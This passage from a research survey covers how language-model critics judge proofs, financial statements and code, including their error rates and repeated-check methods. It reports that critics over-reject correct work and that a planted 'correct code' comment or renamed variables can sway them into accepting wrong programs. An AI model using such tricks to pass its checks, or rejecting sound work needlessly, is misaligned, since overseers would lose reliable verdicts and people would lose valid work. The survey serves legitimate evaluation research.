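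With a constant push, gains on one kind of solution mostly come with losses on the other. The researchers then made the push depend on the solution. A small classifier uses the critic's activations for the problem and solution to estimate whether the solution is right. The critic is pushed towards strictness if the solution is probably wrong, towards leniency if it is probably right, and not at all in between. The table shows the results on Hard2Verify's first-error task.

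| Critic | Right solutions accepted | First error located | Average of the two | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 94.0% | 12.8% | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, strict prompt | 78.6% | 18.0% | 48.3% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, strict prompt and adaptive push | 76.2% | 21.5% | 48.9% | 33.4% |
| FARE-20B, usual prompt | 76.2% | 28.5% | 52.4% | 41.5% |
| FARE-20B, usual prompt and adaptive push | 81.0% | 37.3% | 59.2% | 51.1% |

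FARE-20B located the first error in 14 more of the 158 flawed solutions and accepted 2 more of the 42 correct ones. A change in strictness alone can't improve both rates. The extra skill probably comes from the classifier, which the researchers trained on labelled solutions and which acts as a second checker.

Qwen3-8B's results look more like a shift towards rejecting solutions. The strict prompt raised the model's balanced F1 from 22.4% to 29.1%, but the share of errors it located rose by only 5 points, while the share of correct solutions it accepted fell by 15. Balanced F1 penalizes a gap between these two rates, so it can rise even if their average falls. A higher balanced F1 is therefore not enough to show that a prompt has made a critic better at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

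### Earlier repairs make critics more lenient

Strictness can also change without anyone intending it. Many systems ask one model to check a solution and then repair any errors it finds. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested whether such a repair affects the next check. Three open models judged correct solutions from ProcessBench. The question was the same every time, but in some runs the conversation already contained a check and repair of a different solution. In a control condition, it contained an unrelated exchange of the same length.

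The earlier repair lowered the false rejection rate in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 points compared with the control. The researchers also tested the models on flawed solutions to see whether their skill had changed. The threshold for accepting a solution became more lenient in all 15 combinations, and the change remained statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple tests. The change in d′, which measures skill, was not significant in any combination. But the test for d′ was only half as sensitive as the test for the threshold, and most of the estimated changes in d′ were slightly positive, so a small gain in skill is possible.

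Leniency helped here because the critics were too strict to begin with. Ministral-3-14B rejected 69.1% of the correct solutions and accepted only 3.1% of the flawed ones. One of the researchers read 50 of its false rejections and judged 41 of them plainly wrong. In one, the model's output described 5 × 6 × 10 = 300 as correct but the "unit isolation" as inconsistent. The same shift would make an already lenient critic worse.

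The effect of direct instructions varied by model. A strong request for leniency lowered Ministral's false rejection rate by 13.9 points and Qwen3.6-27B's by 4.1, but had no clear effect on Qwen3.6-35B. Two Gemma models barely responded to instructions of either kind, and an earlier repair slightly raised the false rejection rate of one of them. When the two Qwen models could reason at length before answering, their false rejection rates fell from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%, a much larger drop than any change of context had produced.

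### Critics that reject too much

In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) turned the scores of three reward models into pass or fail verdicts and estimated their error rates. On grade-school mathematics, Nvidia's AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. A second model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of right ones. On programming problems, the third model accepted 53% of wrong solutions and rejected 23.3% of right ones.

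AceMath's 2.0% may not hold for a generator's own mistakes, because the wrong answers in this test were correct answers in which the researchers had changed numbers or added bugs. The training results give some reason for doubt. Judging by its error rates, AceMath should give a better training signal than the other mathematics model (Youden's J of 0.59 against 0.46). Yet a small Llama model trained on AceMath's verdicts ended with an accuracy of 52.5%, compared with 64.0% for one trained on the other model's verdicts.

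The most extreme rejection rates come from accounting. *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) gave critics simplified financial statements from 43 large American companies and asked whether the numbers were consistent. Some versions were clean, and others had one altered number. Of 14 complete model runs, 9 flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements as inconsistent. The table shows some of these runs.

| Critic | Clean statements flagged | Altered statements missed |
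|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.9% | 50.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% |

The critics' arithmetic was mostly right. In Cisco's statement, GPT-4.1 added up cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and objected that this didn't match the total current assets of $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consisted of items that the simplified statement doesn't list. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 came from a real but harmless difference like this one.

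The prompt probably contributed, since it included a checklist of sums to verify and did not warn that some items might be missing. Panda wrote a version with that warning but did not use it to compare the models. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean statement under two other prompts.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score depended partly on a formatting clue. Some altered numbers had decimals in statements that otherwise used whole millions. When Panda rounded them, Sonnet 4 missed 21% of the altered statements, though it still flagged no clean ones.

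### What decides the direction

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker accepts or rejects too much depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model. Programs that match answers mostly reject too much, but a program that tests only a stand-in for the real goal can accept too much. Language models that judge answers mostly accept too much, while tests that language models write for code often reject correct programs.

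Whether a language-model critic accepts a solution seems to depend largely on how it treats missing material. The critic filled in the missing cases in olympiad proofs and accepted them, but when balance sheets omitted items, it compared a partial sum with the total, mistook the difference for an error and rejected them. A checklist of sums gives a critic something definite to object to, whereas an open request to assess an argument leaves it to find its own objections. This would explain why Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 49% of the faulty sections in DeltaBench's long reasoning traces but flagged every clean financial statement.

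A critic's lean also depends on the model, even when the task and prompt stay the same. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged none of the clean financial statements, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged all of them under the same instructions. Upgrading to a newer model can therefore reverse a critic's lean, and users will notice only if they measure both error rates again.

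## Several checks in place of one

Someone who can't switch to a better critic can run the same one several times and combine the verdicts. A majority vote barely helped on Hard2Verify. Unanimous checking, which accepts a solution only if no check reports an error, lowers the false acceptance rate and raises the false rejection rate. How much both rates change depends on how often the checks make the same mistake.

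### Three ways to repeat a check

In November 2025, Huang and colleagues compared three versions of the method, which they call pessimistic verification. In the simple version, the critic reads the whole proof several times, with no memory of its earlier readings. In the vertical version, the researchers cut the proof into pieces of a few lines, and the critic examines one piece closely in each check.

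The progressive version combines the two. The critic first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter. A proof is rejected as soon as it fails a check, so only proofs that passed the earlier checks get a closer reading. With three rounds, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 checks.

A critic often notices a subtle error in only some of its readings, which gives unanimous checking an advantage over a majority vote. If a critic notices a particular error in 30% of independent readings, then in nine readings it will notice the error at least once 96% of the time, but in a majority of them only 10% of the time. On 300 proofs from IMO-GradingBench, adding more votes hardly changed the scores under majority voting, while simple unanimous checking kept improving.

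The method relies on baseless objections being rare, because a single one is enough to reject a correct proof. The researchers argue that current models usually give sound reasons when they object.

### Gains and costs

The largest test used all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, with GPT-5 mini as the critic. The rates for a single check can be calculated from the balanced F1 and the true positive rate in the paper.

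| Method | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check of the whole proof | about 34% | 8% |
| Progressive checking, up to 7 checks | 18% | 15% |

Balanced accuracy rose from about 79% to 83%. Most of this gain comes from making a lenient critic stricter. The signal-detection measure d′, which separates skill from strictness, rose only from about 1.8 to 1.9.

The researchers also ran the method on Hard2Verify and on a set of university-level problems that GPT-5 had labelled. It improved nearly every model they tested. Weaker models improved more at catching errors but also rejected correct proofs more often.

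Repeated checks can be very expensive. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeekMath-V2 runs 64 checks on each of many candidate proofs, so a single olympiad problem can take thousands of model calls. They compared methods by token use, weighted by price, and the progressive version was the most efficient on all three sets. For GPT-5 mini, both the simple and the progressive versions gained more than longer reasoning did with the same number of tokens, and they were faster because many checks can run at once.

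The team then used the checks to help Gemini 3 Pro Preview solve the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The model wrote proofs and revised them until the critic accepted them, and the researchers graded the results out of 42. The model scored 13 without any checks, 17 with 12 simple checks per proof, and 22 with the progressive version, which also used about a quarter fewer tokens than the simple one. The team ran each method only once, and the five-point difference between the simple and progressive versions came from two problems.

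In the same test, the final proofs for two of the problems scored 0 with every method. The researchers counted the tokens used until the critic accepted a proof, so these worthless proofs seem to have passed 12 checks in a row.

### Rejections that turned out to be right

Some of the apparent rise in false rejections comes from errors in the human labels. Huang and colleagues' review of 20 proofs that GPT-5 had rejected and the human graders had passed, described earlier, also covered three other critics:

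| Critic | Serious error that the graders missed | Minor error | Baseless objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

In 27 of the 50 supposedly false rejections by the three stronger models, the model had found a serious error. GPT-5 mini rejected 15% of the proofs counted as correct. If its 20 cases are typical, half of those rejected proofs were actually wrong, and its false rejection rate would be about 8%, roughly what a single check appeared to have. The rate for Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, needs no such correction because nearly all its objections were baseless.

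The review is limited because the samples are small and the researchers judged their own method's rejections. They reread only the proofs that the critic had rejected, so the false acceptance rate still omits any unnoticed errors in proofs that the critic accepted.

### If the checks were independent

Take the lenient critic from the first section, which accepts 60% of wrong solutions and 95% of right ones. If eight checks by this critic were independent, the shares that pass all eight would be:

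- wrong solutions: 0.60⁸ ≈ 1.7%
- right solutions: 0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

The checks would reject about a third of the right solutions, but the user could trust an acceptance much more. If only 100 of 1,000 submissions are right, eight independent checks would accept about 66 right solutions and 15 wrong ones. About 81% of accepted solutions would then be right, compared with about 15% after one check.

### What eight passes did in practice

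Kong and colleagues measured the effect of eight passes with the critic they trained for AdvancedMathBench. The table compares their results on 94 proofs with what independent passes would give.

| | One pass | Eight passes, if independent | Eight passes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 77.0% | nearly 100% | 85.0% |
| Valid proofs accepted | 81.4% | about 19% | 79.4% |

The rates are consistent with a set of 34 valid and 60 invalid proofs. On that assumption, eight passes accepted 9 invalid and 27 valid proofs, while a single pass accepted about 14 invalid and 28 valid ones. A difference of about five invalid proofs gives only a rough measure of the gain. But the departure from independence is far too large to be chance, since independent passes would have accepted only about 6 or 7 of the valid proofs.

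The critic gave most proofs the same verdict every time. It accepted 79.4% of the valid proofs on all eight passes. A single pass accepts 81.4% on average, so the other valid proofs add only about 2 points, which means a single pass accepts them about one time in ten. The critic accepted 15% of the invalid proofs on all eight passes, and by the same reasoning, a single pass accepts the rest about one time in eleven.

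This consistency is surprising because the researchers kept only proofs that Intern-S2-Preview-35B, the model they later trained into this critic, was unsure about. Training may have made the critic's verdicts more uniform without correcting all of them.

A critic's average acceptance rate doesn't determine how much repeated checks help. Suppose the lenient critic accepts half of all wrong solutions every time and the other half 20% of the time. It still accepts 60% of wrong solutions on average, but 50% pass all eight checks, compared with 1.7% if the checks were independent. Suppose it also accepts 90% of right solutions every time and the rest half the time. It then accepts 95% of right solutions on average, and about 90% pass all eight checks. Passing eight checks would therefore multiply the odds that a solution is right by 1.8, compared with 1.6 for one check and about 39 for eight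 independent checks.

### Solutions that nearly always pass

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, from July 2026, turns this idea into a general model. Each wrong solution has its own chance α of passing a check, and checks of the same solution are independent. After k checks, the share of wrong solutions that the critic still accepts is the average of αᵏ.

That average is larger than the average α, raised to the power k, which would be the result if the checks were independent. Each check removes mostly the flawed solutions that are easy to catch, so the ones that reach the next check are harder to catch. The first check therefore catches the share of flawed solutions that its error rates suggest, and each later check catches a smaller share of those that reach it than the check before.

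The paper measures the dependence by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong solution:

ρ = variance of α / [average α × (1 − average α)]

If every wrong solution has the same chance of passing, ρ is 0 and the checks are independent. If each wrong solution either always passes or always fails, ρ is 1 and a second check adds nothing.

The table shows the share of accepted solutions that are right in two of the paper's examples. In both, half of the solutions are right and a single check accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, with a correlation of 0.3. In the first example, the critic never rejects a right solution. In the second, it accepts right solutions 67% of the time on average, and their chances of passing vary too.

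| Checks | First example, if independent | First example, partly dependent | Second example, if independent | Second example, partly dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 83.2% | 75.1% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 77.6% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 98.2% | 78.7% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 98.2% | 99.97% | 75.1% |

In the first example, someone who assumed independence would expect 6 wrong solutions in a million to pass ten checks, but the real number is about 18,000. In the second, checks beyond the fifth lower the share of accepted solutions that are right. Some wrong solutions are almost certain to pass each check, but few right ones are, so a long series of checks removes right solutions faster than it removes the remaining wrong ones. After 20 checks, only 62.3% of accepted solutions are right, a smaller share than after one check.

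Some wrong solutions may pass every time. If they make up a share s of all wrong solutions, and a share p of all submissions is right, then no number of checks can raise the share of right solutions among those accepted above

p / [p + (1 − p) × s]

This assumes that the critic never rejects a correct solution. With s at 10%, the limit is 91% if half the submissions are correct and 53% if only a tenth are.

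Checking each wrong solution twice is enough to estimate ρ, but the ceiling is much harder to measure. The paper simulated one critic that always accepts a tenth of the wrong solutions and another that accepts the same tenth 97% of the time. The first critic has a ceiling of 91%, and the second has no ceiling. Their results were almost identical with five checks per solution, and it took 50 checks per solution to tell them apart.

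The paper tested the model only on simulated data, but Kong and colleagues' results allow a rough application to real proofs. If invalid proofs' chances of passing follow a beta distribution, as the paper's formulas assume, a correlation of about 0.8 would account for acceptance rates of 23% after one pass and 15% after eight. At that correlation, 64 passes would still accept about 10% of the invalid proofs.

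### Nine judges and about two votes

Using different models should make the checks less dependent on one another, but the models' mistakes still overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this overlap by having nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. For each pair, the models decided whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

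Kohli calculated the correlation between the errors of every pair of judges. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the panel carries as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.18 votes. By this formula, even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth no more than about 2.6.

All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%.

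Choosing judges from different developers made little difference. The average correlation was 0.389 for pairs from different developers and about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same developer. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step first raised the average correlation and lowered the panel's worth to 1.94 votes.

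These results come from short language questions, some of which human readers also disagree on, and the judges are no longer leading models. But ambiguity does not explain the overlap, because the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. In a second test, where judges picked the better of two answers, the panel was worth 1.99 votes. Nobody has measured this for critics of long proofs, where the overlap could be larger or smaller.

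### Finding an error and confirming it

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to reject as many wrong solutions as possible while rejecting at most a small, fixed share of right ones. They found that more votes from the critic helped at first, but the gain levelled off whatever the limit on false rejections. Extra votes give a better estimate of how likely the critic is to reject a solution, but a wrong solution that it rarely rejects is still hard to tell from a right one.

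The OSVerify system divides verification between a proposer and a validator. The proposer looks for possible errors, first in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller pieces of it. The validator takes one suspected error at a time and classifies it as not real, minor, or serious enough to make the solution wrong. It judges each suspected error several times, and OSVerify rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts on any one error reaches a threshold. The proposer can therefore flag many doubtful errors without causing many false rejections.

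The design is based on the old observation that models often fail to find mistakes they can correct once someone points them out. The table gives the share of wrong solutions each method accepted when it could reject at most 5% of the right ones. FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to research problems, and Putnam100 contains solutions to university competition problems.

| Critic | Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
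|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Voting | 62% | 31% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify | 30% | 15% | 42% |
| gpt-oss-120b | OSVerify, trained validator | 10% | 17% | 38% |
| GPT-5 mini | Voting | 42% | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5 mini | OSVerify | 17% | 14% | 40% |

Each set has only 35 to 50 correct solutions, so a 5% limit allows one or two false rejections. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same solutions, and a user who had to set one in advance would probably do worse. Even so, OSVerify accepted fewer wrong solutions than voting did, on every set and with both critics. The gain was smallest for GPT-5 mini on Hard2Verify, where voting already worked well.

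### Checks on open research problems

Open problems have no answer key, so a system that searches for proofs has to use its own checks to decide when it has finished. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 Pro writes and revises a proof and another copy of the model criticizes each draft. The critic normally remembers earlier rounds so that it can follow the progress, but the system replaces it with a fresh copy every three rounds. If a critic that remembers earlier rounds accepts a draft, a fresh critic has to accept it too before the system returns the proof.

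The team entered the system in First Proof, a test on research problems whose solutions nobody had published. The organizers describe its ten problems in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), and expert referees graded the proofs. They judged 6 of ProofCouncil's proofs correct, apart from minor revisions at most. Three of the ten problems show how the critics behaved:

- On problem 10, the critic with a memory accepted the draft in seven different rounds. A fresh critic rejected it every time. The referees agreed with the fresh critics that the proof was incomplete.
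- On problem 8, the critics accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim. The references that the proof cited did not establish the claim, and the referees rejected the proof.
- On problem 3, the critic rejected the proof in every round, but the referees judged it correct, with at most minor revisions.

The result on problem 10 fits the earlier finding that a critic becomes more lenient when the conversation already contains checks and repairs. A critic in a new conversation avoids that influence but still shares the author's blind spots, since both are the same model. Schmitt and colleagues later showed the proof of problem 8 to GPT-5.5 Pro again. The model identified the critical part as the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions when given the human solution, and agreed that the claim was unproved when given the referees' reports.

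ProofCouncil cost about $350 per problem, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro cost about $12 and solved 4 problems. ProofCouncil's two additional solutions can't be credited to the critics alone, because the system also consulted other models and ran computations. In the next round of First Proof, in October, ProofCouncil solved 9 of 10 problems and GPT-6 Astra solved 7, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). The organizers had changed both the problems and the grading, so the rounds are not directly comparable.

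The team also tried 30 open problems from mathematicians, who commented on 21 of the results. They found no false proofs among the outputs that claimed to solve the stated problem. But two outputs had solved an easier version of the question, and a critic that interprets the question the same way as the solution's author is unlikely to notice this.

*Viva La Vida* describes a system that tried to find the largest share of a two-way exchange that an adversary can erase without stopping one side from learning the other's message. The answer lies between 3/5 and 2/3. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked every proof that claimed to settle the question, and all three had to approve it.

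Over 186 hours, 12 proofs reached the critics, and none passed. In 10 of these cases, Claude gave no usable verdict, and the system counted this as a rejection, as in the round described earlier. Even a perfect proof would have been rejected in those cases, and nothing in the output alerted the researchers. Recording a missing verdict separately and asking for it again would fix this.

Gemini approved three of the proofs, calling one "mathematically rigorous, complete", while GPT rejected all three. A system with Gemini as its only critic would have reported all three as solutions. A majority vote would also have rejected them, because no other critic approved any proof. No expert has judged the three proofs. The study also had no comparison in which one model was run several times, so a second opinion from the same model might have worked as well.

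The rejections also caused a problem in the system's shared library, which saved useful statements from earlier proofs and from the critics' reviews of them. Of the 93 statements added during the runs, 24 came from reviews of rejected proofs. One was that a certain calculation gives 4/9 "not 5/8". The critic had written this to refute a proof, but a later reader of the library would see it as an established fact. About 12% of the library's answers to the proof-writing models cited at least one statement of this kind, though the study did not measure whether these statements led to errors.

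The strongest models can also agree that a flawed proof is correct. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for more than 55 years. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra checked an early draft in twelve independent rounds and found no error. OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error and suggested repairs for the three places it affected. OSVerify also found mistakes in each of eleven papers that OpenAI had released after an internal review by its own model. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the papers' main conclusions still held after the corrections.

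Liu helped develop OSVerify and co-wrote the Manin proof. The examples are selected successes, with no count of false alarms. The comparison also doesn't hold computing effort equal, since OSVerify typically spends one to five hours on a paper. It does show that models from two companies can miss the same error and accept the work twelve times in a row.

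## Judging whether a short program is correct

Unlike a proof, a short program can be tested by running it. People still ask critics to judge programs by reading alone, because running them takes a working environment and a set of tests, as Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) point out in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*. The critic gets a description of the task, called the specification, and a function that is often only a few lines long, and decides whether the function does what the specification asks. Many critics reject correct functions more often than they accept wrong ones.

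### A bug that a reader has to simulate

Suppose the specification asks for the longest run of consecutive rainy days in a list, and a generator writes this Python function:

```python
def longest_rain(days):
    best = 0
    run = 0
    for day in days:
        if day == "rain":
            run = run + 1
        else:
            best = max(best, run)
            run = 0
    return best
```

Every line looks sensible. The function counts rainy days in `run`, and when a dry day ends the run, it stores the length in `best` if it is the longest so far. For the list dry, rain, rain, dry, it correctly returns 2. It can fail only if the longest run includes the last day, because no dry day follows to trigger the storing step. To see this, a reader has to think of a list like rain, dry, rain, rain and follow both variables through it:

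| Day | `run` afterwards | `best` afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| rain | 1 | 0 |
| dry | 0 | 1 |
| rain | 1 | 1 |
| rain | 2 | 1 |

The function returns 1, but the right answer is 2. Choosing a list that exposes the bug is harder than tracing the variables through it. Changing the last line to `return max(best, run)` fixes the bug. A critic can still wrongly reject the repaired function, for example because it doesn't recognize "Rain" with a capital letter, a case the specification doesn't mention.

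### Bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI's CriticGPT, which McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) describe in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, was an early attempt to train a critic for code. It was a GPT-4 model trained on human ratings to write critiques of ChatGPT's answers, which were mostly Python code. The researchers tested it on ChatGPT programs into which paid reviewers had inserted subtle bugs, and on others with ChatGPT's own bugs, which a human rater had already noticed.

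People had more trouble finding the inserted bugs than the natural ones. Reviewers were asked to check that a model critic missed each inserted bug in at least one of three attempts, while the natural bugs were included only because someone had already caught them.

The human reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each program and could run the code. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. On the natural bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of comparisons. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the Python libraries the programs used.

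In one example, a function was supposed to open only files in the directory `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT reported that a user could get around this check with a similarly named directory. A file in `/safedir_old`, for instance, would pass.

The model critics also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a given bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The researchers made this trade-off adjustable by having the system write many candidate critiques and choose the one with the highest value of

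predicted human rating + weight × number of passages criticized

A larger weight produces longer critiques, which identify more real bugs but also include more invented ones. Human reviewers who edited CriticGPT's drafts caught about as many bugs as the model alone and included fewer invented ones.

Every program in these two sets had a known bug, so the study gives no false rejection rate for correct programs.

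### Both error rates on correct and buggy functions

In March 2026, Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* measured how often models accept buggy programs and how often they reject correct ones. It used more than 700 small Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a set of algorithms with known defects. Each task had a correct program and a buggy one. The bugs are mostly small changes, such as a wrong operator, a wrong value or a missing step.

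Five models judged the programs without running them. The simplest prompt asked only for Yes or No. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was No. Each table cell gives the percentage of buggy programs accepted, then the percentage of correct programs rejected.

| Critic | Prompt | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
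| GPT-4o | Verdict only | 2 / 26 | 4 / 36 | 11 / 35 |
| GPT-4o | With explanation | 0 / 59 | 0 / 74 | 5 / 45 |
| GPT-4o | With explanation and fix | 0 / 71 | 0 / 89 | 5 / 58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Verdict only | 9 / 26 | 10 / 35 | 23 / 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation | 7 / 23 | 11 / 35 | 23 / 23 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | With explanation and fix | 5 / 34 | 8 / 40 | 18 / 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verdict only | 2 / 26 | 7 / 59 | 5 / 40 |
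| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation | 1 / 34 | 7 / 56 | 3 / 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With explanation and fix | 1 / 36 | 5 / 62 | 3 / 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Verdict only | 17 / 57 | 4 / 75 | 28 / 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With explanation | 7 / 87 | 0 / 92 | 5 / 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With explanation and fix | 6 / 84 | 2 / 88 | 30 / 78 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | Verdict only | 7 / 36 | 5 / 61 | 40 / 40 |
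| Mistral Small 3.1 | With explanation | 15 / 31 | 7 / 48 | 40 / 33 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | With explanation and fix | 5 / 49 | 4 / 74 | 28 / 63 |

The figures for GPT-4o with the longest prompt come from a repeat run, and the first run gave similar false rejection rates of 73%, 88% and 60%.

Compared with the verdict-only prompt, the longest prompt raised false rejection for every model on every benchmark and lowered false acceptance in 14 of the 15 cases. Asking only for an explanation had less consistent effects. It made GPT-4o and Llama much stricter, barely changed Gemini and made Mistral more lenient.

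The longest prompt made GPT-4o reject 451 correct MBPP programs, up from 184 with the simplest prompt. With the simplest prompt, it had accepted only 19 buggy programs, so even if it now caught all of them, it rejected about 14 more correct programs for each extra bug caught. Because GPT-4o rejects nearly nine in ten correct programs with the longest prompt, as well as nearly all buggy ones, a rejection is very weak evidence of a bug, but an acceptance is strong evidence that the program is correct.

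False acceptance was highest on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs under two of the prompts. This is possibly because the programs implement well-known algorithms, and a critic that recognizes an algorithm may overlook a small change to it.

All three prompts require the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't help the critic reach its verdict, though expecting to write one can affect it. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it had rejected a program that it then described as correct. Gemini contradicted itself 147 times, mostly by accepting a program and then describing a fault in it.

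### Wrong objections and wrong diagnoses

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct programs by their main objection:

- 48% claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would show it.
- 14% relied on a requirement that the specification doesn't contain.
- 13% claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using < instead of ≤.
- 12% misread the specification.

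Complaints about speed or style were rare. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that missing context was not a major cause of earlier models' errors, though a critic might object to a call to a function it can't see.

Even when critics correctly rejected a buggy program, they often misdescribed the bug. Their explanations matched the recorded symptom, such as a wrong output, in 91% to 100% of cases, but matched the type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The symptom is easy to guess because most bugs produce a wrong output.

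In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number stops when the number equals 12 instead of 0. A critic rejected it on the grounds that the loop stops too early on 12345, 11223305 and 4123459. The loop removes one digit at a time, so it does stop early on 12345, when the number reaches 12. The other two numbers never become 12, so the loop would reach 0 and run forever. The critic traced the first input correctly but wrongly extended the result to the other two.

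Jin and Chen also built a filter that runs the original program and the critic's proposed fix on tests, and overturns the rejection if the original holds up. The average false rejection rate with the longest prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. However, the filter uses the benchmarks' own tests, which a person reviewing new code would not have.

A different prompt can also reduce false rejection without running the code. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o accepted 52% of the correct HumanEval programs with a plain prompt and 85% with a prompt called Behavioral Comparison. These figures cover only correct programs, so they don't show whether the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate or just more likely to accept any program.

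### Changing only comments and names

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether critics react to parts of a program that don't affect what it does. They took 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong programs that people had submitted to beginners' contests, in five programming languages, and removed all the comments. Then they made one change at a time, either adding the comment "correct code", replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings, or adding comments that described a different task.

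The table shows the results for Python. The first number is the percentage of wrong programs accepted, and the second is the percentage of correct programs rejected.

| Critic | Unchanged | "Correct code" comment | Random names | Comments describing another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 / 15 | 49 / 8 | 45 / 13 | 18 / 40 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37 / 20 | 48 / 12 | 48 / 16 | 24 / 31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19 / 36 | 35 / 17 | 31 / 27 | 15 / 51 |
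| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 / 51 | 42 / 17 | 18 / 50 | 7 / 76 |

The two-word comment made every critic accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Llama's balanced accuracy rose from 66% to 71% because it had been very strict and the comment made it more lenient. Comments describing another task made every critic stricter.

Random names made most of the critics more lenient, although they make a program harder for people to read. Adding enough unused functions had a similar effect. With eight of them, Gemini accepted 53% of the wrong Python programs instead of 37%. When Gemini had to write test cases before its verdict, the "correct code" comment still raised its false acceptance rate, by 7 points instead of 12, and its accuracy on unchanged programs fell.

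These critics date from 2024 and early 2025. *CodeJudgeBench* removed the comments from model-written programs and asked newer critics to choose the correct program from each pair. Average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.3%, so ordinary comments seem to help critics only slightly, if at all.

### Why critics of code and critics of proofs err differently

GPT-4o accepted 37% of the wrong Python programs in Moon and colleagues' test, but only 2% to 4% of the buggy ones that Jin and Chen took from HumanEval and MBPP. It also rejected fewer correct programs in Moon and colleagues' test than in Jin and Chen's. The same model can therefore lean toward accepting or rejecting short programs, which suggests that the task and the prompt are causes.

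The bugs differ in kind. A changed operator in a textbook function tends to stand out, while a contestant's wrong program may follow a sensible plan but fail on a few inputs. Wrong proofs by strong generators are more like the contestant's program. The prompts also differ, because Moon and colleagues let the critics reason before giving a verdict.

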